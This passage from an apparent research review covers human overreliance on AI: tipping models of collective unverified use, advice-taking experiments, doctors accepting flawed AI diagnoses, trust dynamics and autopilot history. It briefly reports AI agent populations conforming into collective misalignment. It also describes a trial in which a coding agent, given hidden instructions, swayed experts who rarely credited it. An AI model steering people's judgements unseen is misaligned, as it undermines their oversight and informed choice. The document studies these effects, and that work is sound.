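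Differences between people can keep a team from tipping. If a quarter of the team with θs = 6 always check because their work is dangerous, and another quarter never check, only half the team responds to colleagues. A rise of one point in unverified use then leads to a further rise of at most 0.75 of a point, instead of 1.5, so the change dies out and the team has only one stable state. With these numbers, a second stable state exists only if more than two thirds of the team are open to influence. Biswas derives a similar rule for when c varies from person to person. The variation multiplies θs by a factor ρ below 1, so tipping requires θs to exceed 4/ρ.

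Biswas also credits chance and changes in each person's c as they learned, and says that together these kept the group outside the range where two states exist. The role of differences between people is therefore uncertain, because a group of identical people can also drift if c is low. With θ = 10 and c = 0.1, unverified use in the equation is 27% without social proof and rises without a jump to 50% at s = 0.2, 80% at s = 0.3 and 99% at s = 0.6. In the simulation, people verified in only 29% of cases even without social proof, so verifying may have had little advantage from the start. The published curves are also averages of about 20 runs, which could hide jumps in single runs.

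Differences between people don't always prevent a sudden jump. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. When the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people riot, and when it is just over 12.2, nearly all do. With less spread, too few people are willing to go first. Variety reduces the number of states in which a group can settle, and here a wider spread removes the state with few rioters, so a group in that state moves to the one where nearly everyone riots.

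Overreliance in Biswas's model also depended on how people influenced each other. When the simulated people learned only from one another's results, their trust in the AI converged, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 on Biswas's index, whatever the shape of the network. It rose to about 0.51 when seeing others skip the check made skipping more attractive. In this model, it is therefore less of a concern when colleagues tell each other how often the AI was wrong than when they see that nobody is checking.

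Data on other collective behaviour include both smooth and sudden changes. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, used a related model in which the imitation needed for a jump rises in proportion to the diversity of the group. The fall in European birth rates and the spread of mobile phones seemed to be smooth, though there were signs that imitation had sped them up. Applause at concerts in Paris usually faded over several seconds, but twice an audience of about 1,000 stopped within a second. Michard and Bouchaud acknowledge that the data are noisy and that no single example is especially convincing.

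Groups of AI agents can behave more like the simple equation. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that populations of agents held one opinion until outside pressure reached a critical level, then switched abruptly and showed hysteresis. The paper uses an equation of the same family to predict the tipping points. Agents that run on the same model probably differ from one another much less than members of a human team do, which would help explain the contrast.

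Biswas expects collective overreliance in human groups to build gradually as social proof strengthens, and calls this "less dramatic and harder to notice in deployment" than a sudden switch.

### A rival model with a sudden collapse

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion through a different feedback loop. In its model, people who delegate work to AI lose skill, which makes further delegation more attractive. Human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 80% of an expert's. It settles at 0.59 when the AI reaches 85%, and at 0.16 when the AI reaches 90%.

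Randomness makes the collapse come earlier in this model. A fully skilled population would otherwise stay stable until the AI matched an expert, but chance makes some people drift past the point of no return well before then. This result probably differs from Biswas's because Park and colleagues' simulated people can hardly relearn a lost skill, so chance losses accumulate. The simulated people in Biswas's model can return to checking in the next round.

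The evidence for the collapse is weak. Park and colleagues fitted their model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. Those scores changed gradually, so they can't confirm a jump that lies outside the data. Park and colleagues also assumed the strength of peer pressure, which they set at 0.5. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their settings, so the result is stable within the model. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, so researchers could look for the predicted loss of skill now.

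### Institutions as members of the group

The same reasoning applies when the group's members are hospitals, banks or law firms. Then u is the share of institutions that use machine output unchecked, and s covers everything that makes unchecked use more attractive once others do it.

Competition is one source of such coupling. If rival law firms stop reviewing AI-drafted contracts and cut their prices, a firm that still reviews every page loses clients. Liability can have a similar effect. Granovetter assumed that a rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and a hospital that skips a check may likewise be easier to blame if no other hospital skips it. A third source is compatibility. Michard and Bouchaud note that a mobile phone becomes more useful as more people own one. Similarly, a bank that reviews each transaction for an hour will struggle to deal with banks that settle in seconds.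 Traders faced similar pressure when markets moved from the floor to screens. Coupling can also be negative, for example if a firm wins clients by advertising that it still checks.

Sectors often have few decision-makers, so their reliance changes less smoothly. At c = 0.30, the low state is 7% and the tipping point is 50%. If each of 100 independent firms has a 7% chance of skipping checks in a given round, the chance that more than half do so at once is practically zero. With five firms, only three need to skip checks, which happens about once in 300 rounds. Even without a tipping point, when one of five equal firms changes its decision, the sector moves by 20 percentage points.

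A shared supplier has a similar effect because it removes differences between its customers. If one company provides the AI system for most hospitals and an update hides the sources behind each recommendation, c falls at all of those hospitals on the same day because checking becomes harder. Few unaffected hospitals remain to slow the change.

In early 2026, colleagues' influence spread a coding agent through Microsoft one engineer at a time, and a company decision then moved most users of a rival agent to it at once. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers who could start using Copilot CLI, an agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and compared them by what share of colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Where more than a quarter had, the odds that an engineer would try it in a given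 week were 216% higher than where none had. Engineers whose direct manager used it had 82% higher odds of trying it. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' licences for the rival agent, Claude Code, in about a month, and directed them to Copilot CLI.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has yet measured θ, s or c for unverified use of AI, or how much c varies between people. Without those values, we can't use the equation to predict whether reliance will jump in a particular team or sector.

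Some studies measure something close to this. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report odds of adoption, not of unverified use. Engineers under the same manager also do similar work, so they might have taken up the same tool without influencing one another. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups that used it more also gave higher estimates, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those beliefs led to the use or resulted from it.

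Experiments need enough users in each team for social proof to work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) compared workers by how many of their close colleagues had access to Microsoft's Copilot. Even in the group with more access, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it, and the researchers warn that they may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams.

Group totals alone won't show whether reliance tips or drifts. Glaeser and Scheinkman (2001), in *Non-Market Interactions*, found that models with several stable states are empirically indistinguishable from models in which imitation merely magnifies a change. In the equation above, a θs of 6 gives the first kind of model and a θs of 3 gives the second. More detailed data can help. Bisin, Moro and Topa, in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, estimated a model of this type for teenage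 smoking, using data on schools and networks of friends. They found strong peer effects and, often, more than one stable state.

Biswas proposes similar work on AI, using logs that record how often people verify AI output for each kind of task and what they could see their colleagues doing. An experiment could also make unverified use more visible and then less visible again to test directly for hysteresis. For a sector, researchers would also need to know how many institutions decide independently and how many of them depend on the same supplier.

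## Experiments on a single piece of advice

Gao and Lee's model of an operator and Biswas's equation for a group both treat each act of reliance as a choice between two options, such as checking an AI's output or skipping the check. Psychologists have studied what people do when they can also follow advice partway. In the typical behavioural experiment on advice, a participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a revised one (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*).

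The weight of advice measures how far the participant moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a participant who first estimates 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. The participant moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38.

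The measure is crude when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 152, a participant answering in whole numbers could only have kept the first estimate, moved halfway to the advice or adopted it. Some weights of exactly 0 or 1 may therefore come from rounding.

### Three clusters behind one average

The average weight of advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, meaning that people move about a quarter of the way towards the advice on average. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that individual answers typically form three clusters. Some people ignore the advice, some adopt it whole and others land somewhere in between. People who ignore the advice have a weight of zero, which pulls the average down, so the average can be 0.25 even if hardly anyone moves a quarter of the way.

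Himmelstein built this pattern into a model with two stages:

1. The person declines the advice, adopts it whole or decides to compromise.
2. A person who has decided to compromise chooses a weight between 0 and 1.

Anything that affects reliance, such as the advisor's competence, can change the probabilities in the first stage, the weights in the second, or both. The average combines the two:

average weight = chance of adopting + (chance of compromising × average weight among those who compromise)

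If 100 people received an estimate from an algorithm instead of a colleague, the average weight they gave it could rise by the same amount in two different ways.

| | Decline | Compromise | Adopt | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from a colleague | 50 people | 40 people, average weight 0.40 | 10 people | 0.26 |
| Algorithm: more people adopt outright | 40 people | 40 people, average weight 0.40 | 20 people | 0.36 |
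| Algorithm: compromisers move further | 50 people | 40 people, average weight 0.65 | 10 people | 0.36 |

Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to find out which of these explained a well-known result that Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 and called "algorithm appreciation". People gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person, at least when they hadn't just seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the reanalysis, this preference arose in the first stage, as in the second row of the table. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, and the weights they chose when compromising did not drive the effect. Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed a forecasting study of their own and found a first-stage preference for algorithms in long-range forecasts, which they had not detected before.

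In an experiment by Schultze and colleagues (2015), participants estimated the distances between European capitals. According to the reanalysis, people often declined advice that was close to their own estimate, perhaps because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. But their general tendency to favour their own estimates came from the second stage, in which they moved towards the advice but not very far. Partial reliance is therefore common, even though many single decisions are all-or-nothing.

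The clusters alone don't show whether the same people ignore advice every time or everyone ignores it on some questions and adopts it on others. Himmelstein and Budescu found substantial differences between individuals in all three datasets. Some people tended to choose between the two estimates, while others tended to average them.

### Giving an answer instead of "I don't know"

People who consult a chatbot often have no estimate of their own. They can accept the chatbot's answer, guess or admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how access to an AI affects that choice.

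Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their language model almost always got wrong, so following it could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool. One group had access to the model's answers and another did not. In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The last two columns of the table give the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

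| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but AI answers appear automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
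| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

An average usually doesn't show how much individuals differ, but one this close to zero limits how much they can. Participants with AI declined an average of only 1% of their six questions, so fewer than one in ten can have declined even once.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. Without money at stake, people with AI access answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Access was assigned at random, so the AI must have led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI access were also much more confident when no money was at stake, with an average rating of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

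People relied on the AI somewhat less when money was at stake. In the third experiment, participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when nothing was. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but the data did not support this. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

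Because participants gave no first answer, these experiments can't measure weight of advice. The researchers also didn't test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. The participants relied on an unfamiliar tool within a few minutes, but many had probably used other chatbots, so their readiness to accept its answers could have developed over months or years.

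### Analysts who took the agent's side

People commonly assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). To test this, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) ran a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code. According to a German news article, Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each analyst took about an hour to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and to recommend either expanding or ending it.

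Along the way, the analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two defensible options, and the researchers flipped a coin to decide which one the agent would favour. They assigned the agent's side on the final recommendation the same way. In hidden instructions, they told the agent to argue honestly for its side and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

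On the four choices of method, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time, because a coin flip set its side. If the agent determined 72% of the choices and had no effect on the other 28%, half of that 28% would match by chance, for a total of 86%. This matches the researchers' estimate that the agent's side shifted the choices by 72 percentage points.

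The trial also measured how often analysts abandoned a side they had already taken, which is its closest equivalent to the standard design of comparing a first estimate with a revised one. The agent's influence raised that rate by 53 percentage points. Its effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 50. But in an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent took on the choices of method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mainly through the choices that led up to it.

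The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A supervisor who read only their explanations would probably have underestimated how much they relied on the agent.

Analysts who followed the agent relied on it but did not over-rely on it, because neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion, and Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether people were persuaded or just went along. Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The 86% figure doesn't show whether a few analysts resisted throughout or many resisted occasionally.

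### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical cases often have a right answer, so researchers can test whether doctors reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

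Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

The errors affected only half of the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, doctors who received flawed advice gave the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. They would then have resisted the bad advice, or never consulted it, more often than they followed it to a wrong diagnosis. The gap between the groups may also reflect the loss of useful help, because doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases and some may have needed it to reach the right answer.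 A third group with no AI would have separated this loss from the harm done by wrong advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

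These citations made physicians much more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time if no source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if one did. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting source raised the rate of switching to the right answer from 34% to 77%.

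Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to judge that a source supported it, which would exaggerate the effect of the citations. The comparison also covers only advice with support and advice without it. Researchers would need to test many levels of evidence strength to learn whether reliance rises steadily or jumps at some point.

### From one decision to change over time

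None of these experiments followed people long enough to see a habit form. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) instead compared people who already had different amounts of experience with AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either a human or an AI, and the researchers studied how readily they changed their answers.

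Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with experience. They thought people who know nothing about AI might be wary of it, those who know a little might overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and those who know a lot might recognise when to question it. The results broadly supported this. People with the least experience were slightly more averse to the AI's advice, those with somewhat more over-relied on it, and overreliance levelled off among the most experienced. This is evidence that reliance does not always increase with experience.

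The least and most experienced participants were different people, so the results don't show that any one person passes through these stages. The groups may have differed in education, occupation or attitude before they used AI. Someone who likes new technology, for example, might use AI more and accept more of its advice. Even if individuals do pass through these stages, the averages for each level of experience could hide sudden changes in a person's reliance.

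The standard experiment has the same limitation because it usually ends within minutes. Kämmer and colleagues note that participants typically don't choose whether to receive advice, and that they have no shared past or future with the advisor. At work, people can decide whether to consult an AI, and they return to it after learning how its earlier advice turned out.

Individual decisions can be all-or-nothing even when a person's reliance grows gradually. Suppose a sales manager makes 100 forecasts a month with an AI's advice and always either ignores the advice or adopts it whole. If she adopts it for 10 forecasts in January, 20 in February and 10 more each month after that, her reliance grows steadily until it reaches all 100 in October. A colleague making the same all-or-nothing choices might adopt the advice for 10 forecasts a month through September and for all 100 in October. An experiment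 that tested each of them on a few forecasts in January could not show whose reliance would grow gradually and whose would jump.

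## Experiments that follow people through repeated advice

Experiments that give the same person dozens of pieces of advice in a row let researchers see how that person responds to each success and each error. The sessions are short, but they come closer than single decisions to showing whether reliance changes gradually or all at once.

### Why learning can look sluggish

In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, each participant corrected grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each. Only about a third of their 0–100 ratings of the AI changed after feedback. The ratings that did change moved nearly as far as they should under Bayes' rule, with a slope of 0.949, compared with 0.494 for all ratings together.

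Suppose that, under Bayes' rule, a person should change their rating by six points after each of three trials. Anna changes hers by two points every time. Ben doesn't change his after the first two trials, then changes it by the full six after the third. Both have made a third of the total change they should have, so researchers can't use the average to distinguish a person who always responds weakly from one who usually doesn't respond and occasionally responds in full.

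If people had changed their ratings at random, the overall slope would have been about 0.31, because only a third of the ratings changed. The actual slope was higher, probably because people tended to change their ratings when the result surprised them. For someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, a correct answer is a surprise of 20 points and an error is a surprise of 80. In the researchers' model, the odds of changing the rating are about 2.2 times as high after the error, other things being equal. When ratings changed, they moved by about 12 points on average.

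Some people hardly ever changed their ratings of the AI. A model with no change best described 42 people in all three tasks, 73 in one or two, and the other 125 in none. These labels are rough because each task had only ten trials. But the people whose ratings never changed in 30 trials had as much reason to change them as everyone else. The AI's results surprised both groups about equally, and both started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of a task, the unchanged ratings were still 29.5 points off, while everyone else's were 21.1 points off.

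These data don't prove that beliefs stay fixed and then jump, because rounding could hide gradual changes. Analyzing only the ratings that changed also tends to raise the slope, because it leaves out the weakest responses. The researchers suggest experiments that vary the incentive to report small changes, which could show how many of the reported zeros reflect no change in belief.

The original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, connects these ratings to reliance. Whether people used the AI's answers depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was, and less on their confidence in themselves. These beliefs carried over between tasks, although the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. A rating ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a rating three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who has watched an AI correct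 grammar well may therefore at first rely on it too much for travel plans.

### What one error costs

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much people's trust in an automated aid rises after each success and falls after each error. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then tried to pick out the ones they had seen. In each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

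| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered participants' trust in the aid roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Trust fell less after an error if participants got the right answer anyway, and rose more after a success if they had been wrong themselves.

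A perfectly rational user would also respond more strongly to errors than to successes, a pattern Yang and colleagues describe as a negativity bias. The version of Bayes' rule that Biswas and colleagues use treats a belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations. If someone believes the aid is right 75% of the time, with the weight of ten observations, a success raises that belief to 8.5/11, or 77.3%, and an error lowers it to 7.5/11, or 68.2%. The loss is three times the gain because errors are less expected. Trust is not the same as an estimate of accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but the threefold difference doesn't show that people overreact to errors.

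Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described an overreaction to algorithms' mistakes, which they called algorithm aversion. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and people then rely less even on algorithms that are better than the alternative. This is compatible with Logg and colleagues' finding that people preferred algorithms when they hadn't just seen them make mistakes.

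The loss of four or five points per error is an average change in attitude, but algorithm aversion also concerns what people do. If a person stops using a machine when trust falls below a threshold, as in Gao and Lee's model, even this small loss can lead someone who is already close to the threshold to abandon a good algorithm.

### Building, losing and repairing trust

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern over a longer sequence of events in automated driving. Participants watched a simulated drive through ten intersections. The car slowed smoothly at most of them but braked late and hard at some. Participants could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over, and they rated their trust after each intersection.

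The researchers analysed 138 people and divided their experience into three phases. Trust grew gradually while the car drove well. It dropped sharply when the car braked badly, then recovered as the car drove well again, but more slowly than it had first grown. On one route, average trust began at about 77 out of 100, peaked at the fifth intersection and fell at the sixth, where the car made its first mistake. It rose again until the tenth, where a second mistake had a much smaller effect than the first.

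These are group averages, and the participants differed a good deal. Liu and colleagues sorted them into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" users. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly after bad braking, and had more trust during the recovery.

The sorting method, k-means clustering, always divides people into as many groups as the analyst requests. Two groups separated the data better than three to six did, but people could still vary continuously from very confident to very sceptical. Fitting a separate model to each group still reduced the error in predicting trust by about 30%, much more than splitting people by age, gender or driving style did.

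Other researchers have found three types of people, based on how their trust changes. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people looked for threats in drone photographs while steering a moving target. They each had 100 trials with an automated detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in step with the detector's results, "oscillators" swung widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" had very little trust throughout. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) and *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) describe the same three types in people who worked with more reliable machines.

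An average over these types would be misleading. If half the oscillators are rising while the other half are falling, their average is flat even though none of them is steady. The types also differed in reliance. Participants could follow the detector blindly or switch screens to check the photographs, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow it without checking.

In *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's advice, and rated their trust in the AI after learning each correct answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer more often if their last trust rating was high. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

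The rate of switching rose fairly steadily with trust, but this trend combines data from many users, so it could also come from individual users switching abruptly at different levels of trust.

### Do people notice when the machine gets worse?

In most of these experiments, the AI was equally reliable throughout. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made its accuracy fall over time. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

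The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first stage to 58% in the last. In the last three stages they did better than the AI but worse than participants who judged the same sounds before seeing its advice. They therefore caught some of its errors but would have done better without its advice.

Every AI recommendation in the last stage was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each wrong answer matched the AI's. Participants agreed with the AI in 42% of cases, but some of those answers would have been wrong without any advice.

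Differences between participants grew over the experiment, which the average doesn't show. With ten cases per stage, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the first stage and 16 in the last. The actual standard deviations were 11 and 25. So the participants were about equally good at first, but by the end some resisted the AI much better than others. The published figures don't show whether they split into two groups or spread out evenly.

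Few of the 48 participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six mentioned a decline in its reliability unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A physician can reject several individual recommendations as wrong without concluding that the whole system is failing.

Schlicker and colleagues expected physicians to resist bad advice better if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it. Half the participants did this, but in the last stage they averaged 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the reversal may not hold up in a larger trial, but the result doesn't support the idea that judging first protects against a failing AI.

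The physicians' confidence may explain this. Among those who judged first, confidence in the initial judgement declined from stage to stage, although the judgements were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so repeated disagreement with the AI may have made them doubt themselves first.

The procedure as described also gave participants no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. The experiments with consistently wrong assistants showed that this makes a decline much harder to detect. The stages always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra warning, but it may also have confused people.

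### Feedback after every case

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians, who each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients and accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points. The AI was right in ten cases and wrong in 11.

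The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and failed to accept 16% of the correct ones, in some cases because time ran out. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but feedback and points did not bring overreliance close to zero.

The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Average trust dropped steeply on the fifth, from 5.4 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale in one of the two series of cases. Participants gave each rating before they learned whether the recommendation was correct, so the drop must reflect how the recommendation or the case looked to them. Although it resembles the sharp loss after an error in the driving study, it can't be a reaction to learning that the AI had failed.

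Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the AI's first wrong recommendation. Participants then accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed. Seeing the AI fail evidently didn't make them better at rejecting its later errors, although those errors may have been more plausible.

Trust declined over the session in one series, by about one point in total after adjustment for which recommendations were wrong, and stayed level in the other. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two series contained different cases and only one had a time limit.

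In both medical studies, participants' trust moved in the right direction, but they still accepted a large share of the wrong advice. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in an AI could be reassured by a drop in trust and still have little idea how many of the AI's errors staff were accepting.

### Does reliance fall faster than it rises?

A single error lowers trust more than a single success raises it, but trust doesn't necessarily fall faster over time, because successes are usually more common. When a person's first and final choices were both right, Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.2 points after the aid succeeded and a loss of 3.7 after it erred. At those rates, trust would rise by about seven points over ten trials with an aid that is 90% accurate. If accuracy then dropped to 60%, trust would fall at nearly the same speed, by about eight points over the next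 ten trials. Gains and losses would cancel out at an accuracy of about 75%.

This calculation treats each gain and loss as fixed, but trust, at least, seems to recover more slowly after a failure than it first grew. The driving study found this pattern, and Choudhury and colleagues also cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes declined even as a system improved, and was hard to rebuild after people had used a bad one.

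The evidence on reliance itself is thinner and less consistent. In the vignette study, 78% of participants accepted a correct recommendation at the 17th case, after repeated errors. That is close to the 84% average for correct recommendations, so it doesn't suggest a lasting loss of reliance. The heart-sound trial never restored the AI's accuracy, so it can't show how quickly the physicians would have started following the AI again. Liu and colleagues' car improved again after its mistakes, but they describe how trust recovered, not how often people wanted to take over.

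These experiments also compress experience. Participants who did the picture study in person finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes and encountered between four and 12 errors. A nurse who receives 20 recommendations a day would reach 40 in two days, but if the system were right 99% of the time, she would encounter four errors in about 20 working days. She might never learn about some of them, and she would have time to forget the others or discuss them with colleagues.

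Short sessions are therefore better evidence of how people respond to each event than of how they change over months or years. They also leave out some causes of long-term change. Schlicker and colleagues note that prolonged use of a highly accurate AI may increase trust while eroding the skill and confidence that physicians need to work without it, but forty heart sounds are too few for anyone to lose a skill. Participants in these experiments also couldn't switch to another product, and no update changed how the machine worked.

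Yang and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that an average person's trust stabilises after repeated use of the same automation. If it stabilises within a few dozen trials, the gradual growth seen in a session can't simply continue for years. Later shifts in reliance would need another cause, such as a better model, a loss of skill or a new rule at work.

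## Autopilot in aircraft and cars: decades of use on record

The experiments with repeated advice lasted minutes or hours, whereas airline pilots work with autopilots for their whole careers. Cars that steer and brake themselves have been available for a much shorter time, but researchers have filmed some drivers from their first weeks with the technology. The aviation evidence is mostly about the sector as a whole, while the car studies cover small groups of drivers.

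### One function at a time

Automation took over flying one task at a time. In 1914 the American aviator Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic device that held an aeroplane level with his hands off the controls. Later autopilots followed radio beams from one ground station to the next. In 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers on board, and from the early 1980s flight management computers could steer an airliner along a whole programmed route. Since the early 1990s, US rules have required large airliners to carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend.

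A regulator either approves a type of aircraft for automatic landing or doesn't, and the runway and the crew need approval as well. But airlines replace their aircraft slowly. If an airline with 100 aircraft replaces ten a year with a type that can land itself, each replacement is a step change, but the share of the fleet with automatic landing rises by only ten percentage points a year. If other airlines start in different years, the share across the whole sector rises even more smoothly. Decades of slow progress can therefore consist of thousands of separate steps.

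### What 90% on autopilot means

In a 2016 audit, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that airline pilots use automation for about 90% of flight time. But the airline pilot Patrick Smith estimated in his book *Cockpit Confidential* that fewer than 1% of landings are automatic. His figure is rough, but it suggests that airlines have widely adopted automatic landing while crews seldom rely on it.

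Even when the autopilot is on for 90% of a flight, pilots choose the route, height and speed, compare the instruments with what they expect, and check each other's entries. The percentage doesn't measure how closely they monitor the aircraft. On a ten-hour flight, two crews might both use the autopilot for nine hours, while one checks the aircraft's position every few minutes and the other hardly looks.

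In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The experiment didn't follow the pilots over the years, so it can't show whether such skills fade steadily or drop suddenly.

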